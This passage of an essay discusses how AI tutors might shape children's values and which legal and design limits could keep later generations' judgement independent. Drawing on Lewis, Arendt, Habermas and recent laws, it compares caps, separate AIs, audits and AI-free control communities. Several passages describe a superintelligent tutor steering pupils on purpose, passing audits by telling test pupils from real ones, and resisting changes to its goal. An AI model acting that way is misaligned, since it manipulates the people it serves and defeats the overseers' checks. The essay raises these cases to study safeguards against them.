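Lewis believed that cultures everywhere had recognised roughly the same objective morality, which he called the Tao. He thought people could improve it, but only from within, as a great poet changes a language he loves. He imagined science advancing until one generation could give its descendants whatever values it liked, through selective breeding, conditioning before birth and a perfected psychology of education. Later generations might have better machines, but the earlier one would have settled how they used them. A small group within that generation, whom Lewis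 called the conditioners, would choose the values.

Lewis admitted that teachers have always tried to influence the young, but he saw two differences. First, the conditioners would have far more power. Plato and Locke had strange plans for children, and Lewis was grateful that stubborn mothers, nurses and children had frustrated them. Second, the conditioners would stand outside the values they taught. Earlier teachers felt bound by what they passed on, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly", whereas the conditioners would be like poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. In Lewis's example, a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country is like an old bird if he believes it, and like a poultry-keeper if he only finds it useful for sons to believe it.

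Lewis expected conditioners who could produce any kind of conscience to follow their own impulses, because they couldn't use conscience to decide which kind to produce.

An AI that learned its values from human writing would start out passing on values it had received, like the grown birds in C. S. Lewis's comparison that teach young birds to fly. Lewis contrasted this with "conditioners", who would choose the values of later generations. Under them, he wrote, the Tao, his name for traditional morality, would be "the product, not the motive, of education". For an AI that consults its former pupils, it would be both, because the AI's teaching would shape the values that later guide it. Lewis's prediction that conditioners would end up pleasing themselves may not apply to an AI, which need not have selfish impulses, but his concern about losing an independent standard still does.

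### What Carlsmith accepts and rejects

Carlsmith thinks Lewis's scenario may be close, since advanced AI could let one generation fix the values of those after it. He finds the programmers in Yudkowsky's account of coherent extrapolated volition noticeably similar to Lewis's conditioners. Even a worldwide democratic process would involve very few people compared with everyone who came later.

How far Carlsmith agrees with Lewis beyond this depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. He thinks Lewis's worry is serious if realism is true. People who controlled later generations' values could then lose sight of the moral truth, and a teacher who helps pupils see that truth would have an authority that a teacher with only preferences lacks. His best guess is that realism is false, but he wants humanity to remain able to notice if it is true.

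Carlsmith thinks Lewis has almost nothing to offer if realism is false. Lewis warns that without the Tao all teaching is tyranny, but Carlsmith calls this a scare tactic that gives no reason to believe in the Tao. A tyrant who dogmatically believed in objective values would still be a tyrant. The warning would apply to every parent, friend and artist as much as to the conditioners, since they all influence what other people care about.

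Carlsmith concedes a difficulty for people who reject moral realism. Suppose someone's deepest value is making paperclips, and a friend wants her to value happiness instead. If there is no moral truth for them to find together, the friend's arguments start to look like a way of rewiring her. The usual solution is to influence people only in ways they would endorse from their own point of view, but a small child doesn't yet have a settled one. A parent who teaches sharing can't first check whether the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who scorned altruism, because there is probably no fact to discover. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, so that parents have to create some of the child's values themselves.

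This supports the objection that someone always shapes children, and Carlsmith thinks shaping them need not be tyranny. He argues that Lewis confuses changing a person's values with affecting which people exist. Breaking into the house of Alice, who loves paperclips, and altering her brain would be a violation, but creating Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive, instead of Alice would not. Carlsmith admits that it is hard to build an ethics on this distinction.

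Lewis also treats freedom as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the earlier generation uses, the later one loses. But suppose Carlsmith creates Bob because he knows that Bob will use a certain machine to make joy instead of paperclips. Bob can still think for as long as he likes and no one is threatening him, so he is as free as someone whose values came from genes and luck.

That is a good argument about freedom, but an AI that consults people also needs their answers to be evidence. Bob's choice is not evidence that joy is better than paperclips, because his creator picked him because he would make it. Likewise, Hanna could be entirely free at eighteen, and the AI could still learn very little from her answer.

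Carlsmith also argues that people who see values as part of nature can still love trees and respect their neighbours, though Lewis assumes they must treat everything, including other people, as raw material. He thinks conditioners can use the values they have now to judge changes to those values. Lewis says they have nothing left to judge by once their own values are open to change. But if someone offered to make them love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse, because they don't want a cruel world.

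He has no complete theory of which influences are acceptable, but he thinks it matters whether a person consents, understands what she is agreeing to and can walk away. He also cares about the method, and is happy for people to try out thought experiments on him but would not let them adjust his brain. He separates making someone safe to live with from making her like oneself. If the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children were a dart that made him permanently kind, firing it would be permissible, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a peaceful neighbour who loves stacking paperclips. By that standard, a teacher may press hard on not hurting other children but should go lightly on the care of the old. At six, Hanna can't give informed consent or walk away, so it matters all the more whether she can still revise what she learned.

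Carlsmith doesn't think that stepping back from shaping the next generation's values is automatically better. That would leave those values to chance and to whoever was still trying to influence them, and there is no special reason to trust nature, which produced smallpox and dementia. But he thinks humanity is nowhere near ready to make lasting choices about future generations' values, and wants more wisdom, fairness and political legitimacy first. A single AI teaching every child would gradually make such a choice.

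### What adults can't plan

In *The Crisis in Education* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt starts from the fact that new people are always being born into an old world. A teacher represents all adults to the child, as if saying "This is our world", and takes responsibility for that world even if he wishes it were different. Arendt thought education should be conservative for the sake of what is new in each child. The young can only change a world that someone has shown them, and adults who train children for a planned future take away their chance to begin something else. She wrote that everything is lost if "we, the old, can dictate how it will look". The Hannah Arendt Center's *For the sake of what is new* (2013) says the teacher's job is only to represent the factual world as frankly as possible.

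On this view, an AI may give Hanna stories about how old people actually live, but it may not choose the mix of stories to make her cohort want residences later, even if residences were better.

Arendt also noticed that a teacher's superiority is temporary. She objected to political thinkers who modelled government on the raising of children, because adults are one another's equals and should not have to live under a permanent teacher. When Hanna's mother is old, she will ask Hanna for advice. But if a superintelligence both teaches and governs, Hanna will be about as far behind it at forty as she was at six, and no parent or school has ever stayed that far ahead of a grown child.

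Critics complain that Arendt relies too heavily on a sharp line between children and adults. Her rule is also hard to apply. Even a frank account of the world has to leave most of it out, and she offers no test of whether something new has survived a child's schooling.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, gives a reason to protect newness that should appeal even to people who care only about results. If moral progress depends on newcomers whose teachers have not put "too heavy a thumb on the scales", a society that can design its successors might end that progress even without a dictator. Each generation would only have to make sure that the next shared its norms. A dictator in such a society would not need secret police, because his subjects would sincerely approve of him.

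Ethical Systems' *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a button that parents could press during a child's infancy to make the child grow up with exactly their values. He thinks parents should not press it, partly because children often have better values than their parents and partly because pressing it would violate the child's autonomy. His essay is about allowing AI systems to outgrow human values, but the example applies equally to an AI that teaches humans. Critics of coherent extrapolated volition have compared it to raising children this way. Its defenders answer that if people want their children to choose for themselves, an AI serving those people would let the children choose.

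The argument from progress is the weaker of Schwitzgebel's two reasons. MacAskill offers his version as a "maybe", by analogy with science, and new views are often worse than old ones. Germans who grew up under the Nazis were more antisemitic than their elders, though their teachers pushed those views on them. If a superintelligence understood ethics better than any child ever would, progress might even require it to steer children's views more strongly. But people could confirm this understanding only by relying on judgements that the superintelligence had not already shaped.

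### Can Hanna answer back?

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas defends ordinary upbringing while arguing against genetic enhancement. His argument helps show which of these an AI tutor would resemble. As *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) explains it, parents who choose a gene for some talent have a purpose that later becomes an expectation. Parents who insist on violin lessons have expectations too, but their daughter can argue with them and perhaps change their minds, whereas she can't argue with her genes. If she rejects the purpose behind a gene they chose, Habermas says, she is stuck with "rejected but irreversible third party intentions". He makes an exception for preventing terrible diseases, because nearly anyone would consent to that.

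He also makes an argument about birth. To see herself as the author of her own life, a person needs some starting point that nobody else decided, and the natural lottery of genes provides one.

Many philosophers found all this unconvincing. Bostrom points out that enhancements could open up more ways of life than they close. The Metapsychology review of *The Future of Human Nature* objects that the genome is one influence among many rather than a program, so it is odd to single it out. The exception for disease is also hard to reconcile with the argument about birth, as *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* notes, since parents who cure a child before birth also replace chance with choice. These objections mostly concern genes and do not address the idea that it matters whether a child can contest what others have made of her.

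A flawless tutor seems closer to upbringing than to genetic modification. It talks with Hanna, doesn't alter her genes, and leaves her temperament to chance. She can still change her mind at twenty-five. Habermas's exception could also apply, since nearly anyone would consent in hindsight to being taught to read.

Answering back works on parents partly because parents have flaws. If Hanna argues with her mother about going to church, her mother may lose the argument, get tired of it, or realize that she never had a good reason. An AI tutor with an answer to everything might never lose. If it foresaw Hanna's objection when she was nine and picked stories that would stop her from raising it, she could talk to it as much as she liked without affecting the outcome.

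She also can't contest an influence she doesn't know about. If nobody tells her that thirty of her forty stories were about residences, she can no more argue with that proportion than with her genes. If she finds out at twenty-five, she will need other books and people with a different upbringing to help her reconsider. Someone who leaves a strict home today can usually find both, but she might find neither if the same AI had taught everyone.

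The tutor is raising Hanna rather than designing her as long as she can find out what it did and her objections sometimes change what it does. The better it predicts her, the closer it comes to designing her. A perfect tutor could avoid this by letting Hanna persuade it, though only on questions where it might be wrong.

### The case for AI teaching

Most of these arguments compare the AI with a decent home and a tolerable school, and many children have neither. The school in rural Anhui turned to AI because it had too few qualified teachers. Some girls grow up in families that think daughters don't need mathematics, and some boys' only teacher hits them. Mill's point about fathers applies here, because parents who keep a child ignorant are using power over someone else.

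Habermas's defence of upbringing assumes that parents listen to their children. A girl whose father treats every question as disobedience can't contest her upbringing in the way Habermas describes, but she might learn how from an AI tutor. The tutor could teach her every subject, answer her questions patiently and give her someone to argue with.

The tutor could also teach Hanna to question it. It could give her both lessons on the Luddites and ask what each leaves out, or show her some of its mistakes with earlier pupils. It could set Mill's examination, in which she has to explain a view she rejects, who holds it and why. It could teach her the case against letting one AI run the schools. She might learn only the criticisms it could answer, but it is hard to limit reasoning to approved subjects. Jesuits taught Voltaire, who became one of the Church's best-known critics.

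Teaching would also benefit the AI, which needs people who can reason well if it is to act on their considered judgements. Adults who can't read a budget or a flood map will give poor answers about taxes and dams, however independent those answers are. An AI that stayed out of schools to avoid influencing the people it later consults could end up following the opinions of people who never had the chance to think the questions through.

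This argument is strong for AI that teaches children alongside other people, but much weaker for AI that replaces them. A girl who hears a narrow range of views at home gains a great deal from a second perspective, but the gain comes from having both. More good teaching from a single AI makes each adult's answers more reliable, but it also makes everyone more likely to make the same mistakes. In a school with no teachers, AI doesn't displace a second perspective, so the case for it is easiest to make in places like rural Anhui.

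### When parents close the door

Keeping the AI from shaping children's values would not bring back varied and open-minded teachers, because parents would have AI tools too. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes where that could lead in an essay about religious homeschooling. He assumes that the worst outcomes don't happen. In his scenario, AI systems broadly do what people want, nobody seizes power, everyone shares in the wealth, and governments neither force people to hear other views nor leave them entirely free to shut those views out.

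In Shlegeris's scenario, AI makes the outside world more frightening. Cheap AI labour can produce endless media that capture people's attention and plan a separate manipulation strategy for each person, so parents have good reason to shield their children. AI also makes shielding them much easier. Parents who try it now have to vet every book and website, find like-minded families, and accept that their children may struggle to find work outside the community. In the scenario, an AI writes ten thousand novels that share the family's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It teaches calculus brilliantly without mentioning evolution, and it reads every message the child receives. If nobody needs a job, the family loses almost nothing by isolating itself, and if the church elders never die, no younger generation takes over from them.

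He imagines a pastor asking an AI what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. The AI replies that they will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it and lose it if they don't, and it gives him a detailed plan. Some families follow the plan. In the year 3000, a homeschool group still meets every Wednesday to teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

Many of Shlegeris's friends expect that such people would choose openness if they thought about it carefully. He doubts it, because he thinks most people care more about the beliefs central to their identity than about a principle such as believing what they would believe if they were wiser. If they were told that a superintelligence had found their faith unfounded, he thinks they would switch to a different AI. This is a guess about psychology, and he says he isn't confident that it will happen. But the German-speaking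 families who resisted American language laws show how hard parents will work to pass on what they value, even with only Sunday schools to help them.

His scenario complicates Mill's argument for variety. A country of a thousand sealed communities has a thousand outlooks, but each child hears only one. A single AI that taught everyone several sides of every question would give each child more outlooks to choose from, but would probably leave the country with fewer real differences. Mill wanted variety across the country, but a child in the pastor's congregation also needs to hear more than one outlook.

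Suppose a sovereign AI declines to teach one such child, Miriam, about evolution because it does not want to influence her values. She grows up without hearing of it, as the AI knew she would. When the AI consults her at eighteen, her answers come from the pastor's lessons. The AI has avoided blame for her views by not teaching her, but they are no more independent of teaching than Hanna's.

Overruling the parents also has drawbacks. An AI that entered every such home to correct what children learned there would gently end the parents' influence, which Plato's founders ended by sending everyone over ten into the countryside. Closed communities may also be among the few places the AI's own slant doesn't reach, and they may be right about something everyone else has forgotten. Their protection from that slant is doubtful in Shlegeris's version, where an AI wrote the novels.

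Mill's examiners would at least make sure that Miriam could explain what evolution is and why biologists accept it, whatever she went on to believe. His rule works less well on questions such as whether a daughter should obey her father. The AI would call that a disputed matter of value and set out both sides, while her parents would say it had taught her to doubt something true.

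## Which limits on AI teaching could keep the next generation's judgement independent?

When an AI declined to teach Miriam, she had only the pastor's lessons, so a useful limit has to let the AI teach while leaving other people to shape part of each child's judgement. Six limits have some precedent in law or in schools. Each has to guard against deliberate steering, unintended influence and steering that someone else ordered, and none handles all three well.

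### A cap on the AI's share

If the AI's share of teaching were capped, it could teach fractions and spelling while people taught the questions on which adults disagree. In the worked model, when the AI did only a small share of the teaching, a fixed independent source stopped the drift while it was still barely noticeable.

New York City already limits pupils' time with AI, though not because of worries about their values. Besides the moratorium for younger pupils, it allows high schools only five supervised pilots. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* lists the conditions, including a limit of 20 minutes a week with a maths coach called Edia. At that rate, a pupil would spend about 150 hours with an AI over twelve years, compared with Hanna's 2,280.

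Minutes are easy to count but don't measure influence very well. Hanna learned about old age in her reading lessons, which few people would call contested. In a 1976 case about Danish schools, the European Court of Human Rights remarked that many school subjects can hardly avoid having "some philosophical complexion or implications". If people taught civics and the AI taught reading, thirty of Hanna's forty stories could still be about residences. An effective cap would have to cover stories, history and nearly everything else about how people live.

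A cap on AI lessons in school would also not block all AI teaching. New York's teachers are still allowed to plan lessons with AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026), so a teacher could read out a lesson on the Luddites that an AI had written. Children also use AI at home. When Idaho's schools superintendent asked a class of fourth graders whether they used AI every day, every child raised a hand, according to Idaho EdNews' *The genie's out of the bottle* (2026).

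From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 2148 requires public-school employees and contractors to be "natural persons", the legal term for humans, but it does not limit minutes of AI teaching (text in GovBuddy's *AB 2148*, 2026). According to EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026), legislators first considered much wider restrictions on technology in schools but dropped them because of concerns about how they would work.

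The law stops a public school from appointing an AI as Hanna's teacher, but the school could still put an adult at the front of the room while an AI gives every lesson on tablets. The law also doesn't cover private schools, although CFT, the teachers' union behind the bill, complains in its *AB 2148 sponsor letter* that two private Alpha Schools in California have already replaced all their teachers.

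A cap on AI teaching reduces deliberate and unintended influence roughly in proportion to the teaching it removes. It does less to prevent steering ordered by a ministry, which can also give orders to human teachers, though teachers are more likely than an AI to disobey. A cap mainly harms pupils who have nobody else to teach them. At the school in rural Anhui, a strict cap would leave many lessons without anyone who knew the subject.

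### One AI to teach and another to consult

The most direct protection against deliberate steering is to have one AI teach and a different one consult those pupils once they are adults. The teacher would not be rewarded for contented adults, so it would have no reason to make people easier to please, and the AI that was rewarded would have no pupils to influence. This protection depends on the two AIs having different owners and on nobody rewarding the teacher for the results of consultations.

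The rule doesn't reduce the slant, because Hanna's answer at eighteen reflects her lessons whoever asks the question. But separation can change how far a slant moves opinion. In the worked model, opinion drifted without end because the AI kept adding its slant to whatever adults currently thought. Opinion would move less if the tutor never saw the consultations and kept teaching the view it started with, 0.2 standard deviations from the adults of that time. With a teaching share of a half, it would move by about 0.17 in the first hundred years after the earliest pupils turned eighteen, compared with 0.30 in the worked model, and it would stop after a total shift of 0.2.

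If adults changed their minds about residences for good reasons, the tutor would also keep pulling each new cohort back towards the opinion of the year it was built. A tutor that learned about the world from newspapers would avoid this problem, but many of the journalists would be its former pupils, so its own influence would return to it through their reporting.

Two AIs with different names might also be copies of one model, with the same idea of a normal old age. Two superintelligent copies might even arrive at the same plan without communicating. And if one government commissions both systems, it can still order them to steer people.

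The closest existing rules are about data. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a California law, AB 1159, bans educational technology companies from using student data to build AI models and extends this protection to about 2.9 million college students. Like the American teachers' union standards, the law would still let a company consult former pupils.

Separation does pupils very little harm. The teaching AI would lose some useful feedback, such as complaints from thirty-year-olds that their maths lessons were useless, but a human school board could collect these and pass them on.

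### Several tutors

A country could license tutors from different developers and traditions, much as Mill wanted schools to compete. If one tutor leaned towards residences, another might lean towards families, and pupils could compare what they had learned. Steering pupils would also be less rewarding, because a tutor that teaches a fifth of them can shift the population's views only a fifth as far as one that teaches them all.

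The benefit of having several tutors depends on how much they have in common. Suppose five tutors each typically lean by 0.2 standard deviations and teach equal numbers of children. If they lean independently, their average lean is typically 0.2/√5, or 0.09. If half the variation in their leans comes from something they share, such as having learned from the same books and websites, the average lean is typically 0.2 × √(0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 0.15. Licensing another ninety-five tutors of the same kind would only reduce it to 0.14.

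Nobody has measured how much of their leanings AI tutors share, though there is reason to think it is a large part. The three chatbots in the American study by Potter and colleagues together moved voters towards the same candidate. Many small developers also adapt a large company's model, so a Catholic tutor and a socialist one could inherit the same habits from it. Government rules also make models more alike, including those that schools use from rival Chinese companies.

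Having a variety of tutors across the country doesn't guarantee variety for a child either. Miriam's parents would choose the tutor that agreed with them. Giving every child at least two tutors, with different owners, would help her more, but her parents would probably object, and the law would give them some support.

Article 13(3) of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) requires states to respect parents' liberty to choose non-public schools that meet minimum standards, and to have their children's religious and moral education follow the parents' own convictions. Article 13(4) protects the liberty to found and run schools. A government that made one AI the only lawful teacher would have difficulty reconciling that law with the covenant. But the covenant doesn't ensure that anyone will open a different kind of school. If every private school licensed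 the same AI because it taught best, children would get the same lessons whichever of those schools their parents chose.

The *Convention on the Rights of the Child* gives more weight to the child's interests. Article 17 requires states to ensure that children have access to material from "a diversity of national and international sources". This is close to a right to independent sources, but the article is about mass media, so applying it to AI tutors would require a broad reading.

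Dividing pupils among several AI tutors would lower the quality of teaching somewhat, since most pupils would not have the best tutor. A tutor also gets to know a child over the years, and some of that knowledge is lost when the child changes tutors. Competition for customers could also favour tutors that do children's homework for them, if children prefer those.

### Reasons without a verdict

An AI could teach the reasons and rival views on a disputed question and let the pupil decide, as in the open answer to Hanna's question about eating pigs. European states already have a somewhat similar duty in their schools under Article 2 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires them to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in the teaching they provide.

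In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education that state schools taught as part of other subjects. The Court rejected their complaint by six votes to one. It held that states set the curriculum and that parents can't demand that schools leave out everything with a moral side, because organised teaching would then become impossible. But a state must ensure that schools teach in "an objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and it may not aim to indoctrinate pupils in a way that disrespects their parents' convictions.

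That test would apply to a ministry that ordered an AI to make four-fifths of school leavers welcome new machinery. It might even cover unintended influence, since the Court added that authorities must take great care that schools don't disregard parents' convictions through "carelessness, lack of judgment or misplaced proselytism". It would be much harder to apply to an AI that no state controlled, or one that a family subscribed to at home.

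Two of the Court's assumptions may also fail. The judges noted that Danish children already picked up information about sex "from several quarters", so schools were mostly making it more accurate. A single AI could replace all of those sources. The Court also assumed that parents get their convictions from somewhere other than the school. Once Hanna's generation has children, the AI's lessons will match the convictions those parents learned from it, so nobody will have grounds to complain.

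Judge Alfred Verdross dissented. He considered the biology of reproduction morally neutral, but thought information about sexual practices, including contraception, always affects a child's conscience, however objectively it is taught. His view explains why neutrality is itself a stance, since even treating a question as open contradicts parents who consider it settled. An AI also has to choose which views to present, and a pupil shown two opinions on the care of the old may never meet a third.

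Human schools still struggle with this after fifty years. *Non-Confessional RE in Denmark and Rights to Exemption* argues that religious education in Danish elementary schools fails the Court's test. According to The European Conservative's *UK Supreme Court Brands Northern Ireland Christian Teaching ‘Indoctrination’*, the UK Supreme Court found Northern Ireland's Christian-focused religious education unlawful on the same grounds.

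In October 2026, New York state passed a law that bars chatbots from presenting their output to users under 18 as a "personal opinion" or leading them to think that the chatbot has an "authority figure role", according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). If the law applies to AI tutors, it would forbid one from telling Hanna "I think eating pigs is wrong" but might allow "Eating pigs is wrong", which a nine-year-old would find harder to question.

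The law's reach is uncertain. Its main target is companion chatbots, and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that several of its categories are broad or undefined. An AI tutor that sets and marks homework has an authority role whatever it tells the child.

Withholding verdicts makes it harder for an AI to steer pupils, whether by its own choice or on someone's orders, because it can't tell them what to think. It does least to prevent unintended slant, which comes mostly from examples and emphasis. A partial check would be to have people who hold each view assess the AI's account of it. Pupils also lose some plain guidance when the AI withholds verdicts. A six-year-old who has been hitting her brother doesn't need to hear the considerations on each side, and an older pupil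 may learn a lot from a teacher who says what she believes and then loses the argument.

### Public records and outside audits

Auditors can detect a slant too small for any one family to notice. Suppose a fair selection would set half of the stories about old age in residences and half in families, but the AI sets 55% in residences. Among 40 stories, Hanna's parents would expect 22 set in residences instead of 20, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. An auditor with 1,600 stories from across the country would expect 880 instead of 800, and chance would rarely shift the total by more than 40.

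The auditor needs someone to decide that an even split is fair, which raises the problem of neutrality again. She also has to think of counting stories about old age. Audits therefore work best against slants that people already suspect, and against steering that the AI was ordered to do, if its instructions are public. They work worst against a superintelligence that steers on purpose, which would know what auditors count and could balance the stories while putting the slant into its tone or into which pupils it praises.

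Keeping records of lessons so that auditors can check the AI's teaching can compromise children's privacy. A girl who knows that officials may read her conversations might not ask the AI whether her father should be hitting her. Auditors could read anonymous samples, or only conversations with invented pupils, but an AI that could distinguish invented pupils from real ones could pass the audit while teaching real pupils differently.

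Present practice falls well short of this. In Estonia, Sutrop argues that teachers can't be responsible for a tool's consequences when they have too little insight into it and too little say in its use. California already requires school districts to involve teachers substantially in choosing teaching materials, including digital ones, according to a legislative analysis of *AB 2148*. Teachers can approve a textbook this way, but not a story that an AI writes when a child asks for one.

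The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. In the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a set of official examples, a learning assistant counts as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but a reading or pronunciation tool that only gives pupils feedback does not.

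Going by these examples, whether the extra duties apply therefore depends mostly on whether the AI grades pupils' work. An AI that told Hanna all forty stories but never marked her work would probably escape the duties, while one that graded her essays would face them even if it told her no stories. The Act's wording is somewhat broader, since it includes evaluations that steer a pupil's learning, so a court might draw the line elsewhere.

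The Act also lists systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. An AI instructed to raise voters who favour residences might be covered, but an AI with an unintended slant would not, nor would one whose pupils later answered a consultation that was not a formal vote. The Commission can add new educational uses to the list if they pose risks at least as great as those already on it. It must consider how much people depend on a system, how old they are, and whether the harm can be reversed. All three factors would support adding AI tutors for small children.

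None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains.

California went further on audits in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess their models' risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who looked for sexual content or encouragement of self-harm would pass Hanna's tutor. For an audit to catch the slant in the tutor's stories, a legislature would have to name a slant in values as a risk and define how much is too much.

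### Communities schooled without AI

A country could keep some communities out of AI teaching and compare their young adults with everyone else's. If half of a child's upbringing came from an AI with a slant of 0.2 standard deviations, AI-taught eighteen-year-olds would differ from the others by about 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers who surveyed 3,200 people from each group would very probably detect that difference in a single year, because chance would rarely produce one above 0.05. Detecting the slant from the national average alone might take decades.

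This limit does not prevent influence by itself, but it can reveal all three kinds, including influences that auditors never thought to count. It would also maintain a group of people who had learned from someone else and might notice things the rest of the country no longer noticed.

The communities would have to be typical. The Amish and the pastor's congregation differ from their neighbours in many ways besides their tutors, so a lottery among willing communities would give a much clearer answer. It would have to include many communities so that one unusual village couldn't distort the result. The AI's influence would still reach them through friends, films and adults who moved there, so the comparison would understate the effect more with each generation.

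New York's moratorium shows that a city can set up an AI-free group quickly but may learn little from it. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, and a coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and others will study its effects and publish a report, according to Our Town Downtown's *School Is Back in Session With New AI Limitations*. But one year is too short to show a change in values. The coalition will also have no obvious comparison group among the city's younger public school pupils, because the same policy applies to all of them, and many will go on using AI at home.

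If AI tutors turn out to be very good, the children in these communities will learn less than other children so that researchers can measure what happened to everybody else. Drawing a new set of communities every twelve years would spread this loss but not remove it.

Human-rights law would allow AI-free schools but restrict how a government ran them. Article 29 of the *Convention on the Rights of the Child* protects the freedom to set up schools, as long as they meet the state's minimum standards and prepare children for "responsible life in a free society", so an AI-free school could not simply teach less. Parents could withdraw their children under the 1966 covenant. Under article 12 of the Convention, a fourteen-year-old who wanted the AI tutor would have a right to be heard and to have her views given weight according to her age and maturity, but no right to decide.

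Under article 14, parents may guide a child's thinking in keeping with her "evolving capacities", so their authority should shrink as she grows. These articles protect a child's freedom to hold and express opinions, but they include no way to check where the opinions came from. A government could listen to children exactly as article 12 requires and still hear only what the AI had taught them.

### Who would write the limits?

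People would want a superintelligence's help writing and enforcing these rules, because it would understand them better than they did. It could draft a definition of a contested question, suggest what share of stories would be fair and build the auditors' software. Even if every suggestion improved the rules, they might still restrict it least where it had the most influence. California's bill shrank because legislators had reasonable worries about implementing it, and a superintelligence could raise reasonable worries about any rule, many of them correct.

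A second difficulty is that if the AI serves the considered judgements of the living population, that population can reconsider any limit on its teaching. Adults who remember a patient and funny tutor may well vote to lift the cap for their own children, and after seventy years almost nobody alive would have grown up without an AI tutor.

Simple rules should survive this better than subtle ones. A parent can check whether there is a human teacher in the room, how many minutes a week the AI teaches and who owns it. Only an expert, probably with AI help, can check whether the teaching is objective and pluralistic. Permission for AI to teach could also expire every ten years unless renewed, so that neglect would lead to less AI teaching. New York's moratorium has the opposite default, because the ban expires after a year.

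Such rules let a cautious founding generation bind later ones who may have better evidence that the AI is safe. If AI teaching really is better, children also get a worse education each time the renewal fails.

The treaties would not be enough, because they bind governments. In *Kjeldsen*, the judges thought pluralism mattered most in state schools, given "the power of the modern State". A sovereign AI could have more of that power than any ministry without having signed a treaty, so its designers would have to build the treaties' duties into it before it started teaching.

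In the table, "partly" means that a limit reduces an influence without stopping it.

| Limit | Deliberate steering | Unintended influence | Ordered steering | How it fails | Cost to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the AI's share | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Values arrive through reading lessons, AI-written lesson plans and AI at home | Worst where human teachers are scarce |
| Separate AIs to teach and consult | Mostly, if owners and rewards are separate | No, though it can stop endless drift | No | The two AIs are copies, or learn from the same people | Small, though lessons may become dated |
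| Several tutors | Partly | Only the part of the slant that tutors don't share | Mostly, unless one body commands them all | Shared training data; parents choose the tutor that agrees with them | Uneven quality, and tutors who know the child less well |
| Reasons without a verdict | Partly | Hardly | Partly | Slant moves into examples, emphasis and the choice of open questions | Less plain guidance, especially for the youngest |
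| Public records and audits | Reveals crude steering | Reveals slants that auditors think to measure | Mostly, if the orders are public | The AI learns what auditors count | Privacy |
| Communities without AI | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Outside influence seeps in; the communities are untypical | Some children miss good teaching |

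## Could the AI correct for its own influence when it consults people it taught?

Every limit on teaching leaves some influence, so an AI that consults its former pupils will find some of its own teaching in their answers. It could try to correct for that when it reads them. A shopkeeper whose scales read 20 grams heavy can subtract 20 grams every time, but only if she has found the error by weighing something of known weight.

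In a made-up example, 40% of adults want to ban boxing in the year an AI starts teaching a country's six-year-olds. Sixty years later, 70% do. If adults are aged 18 to 78 and there are equal numbers of people at every age, the AI has taught everyone under 66, or 80% of adults. Of the adults it taught, 76% want a ban, compared with 46% of those it didn't.

During those sixty years, doctors learned to detect brain damage in boxers much earlier, which is a good reason to change one's mind. The AI also told its pupils many stories about fighters who ended up confused and poor, and few about boys for whom the gym was the best place in town. Suppose the AI will ban boxing if more than half of the population supports a ban. If it simply counts answers, it will ban boxing, but it could correct the count in four ways.

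### Going back to the answers people gave before the AI taught anyone

The AI could ignore the 70% and use the 40% from the year it began teaching, in which case there would be no ban. It would have plenty of evidence of what people thought then, including polls, books and most of that year's internet, and its lessons can't have influenced any of it.

But particular schools, churches and television channels had shaped the adults of that year, and we cannot learn from any upbringing what people value before anyone has influenced them. Perhaps the life humans evolved for, in small bands of hunter-gatherers, comes closest, but those bands differed greatly from one another and had no views on modern institutions such as pensions. The AI could at least disregard values that someone instilled by terrifying, addicting or deceiving people, because those methods do recognisable damage, though this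 would not correct for the effects of ordinary teaching.

The record would also preserve the prejudices of the year it was made. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would avoid favouring a single generation, but it would give most of the weight to people who lived before modern science and only about one-fourteenth to people alive now.

Old answers are even less useful for new questions, and the mismatch grows with every decade. If by the sixtieth year surgeons can repair most of the damage that boxing does, or parents can choose genes that give their children thicker skulls, the 40% were answering a question about a more harmful sport.

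Using a moving average mostly delays the change. If support rises steadily from 40% to 70% over the sixty years, it passes half in year 20. The average of the last thirty years would pass half in year 35, so the same slant would get the same result fifteen years later.

Designers could instead let the AI follow current opinion but penalise it for moving far from the old values. Someone would have to choose the strength of the penalty, and nobody could test that choice without watching whole societies live under it. If the penalty were part of the AI's goal, the AI would resist anyone who later tried to weaken it, so the old values would still constrain people long after those who held them had died.

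### A model of people whose AI holds them back

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled a related danger, in which a population's AI assistants keep pulling people towards what they used to value.

In their simulations, 1,000 people each have a personal assistant. A person's values, V, are a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for the whole society and 20 for the person's own community. Another point, E, represents the values that would serve people best in present conditions. It moves as conditions change, sometimes gradually and sometimes in jumps. People do better the closer V is to E.

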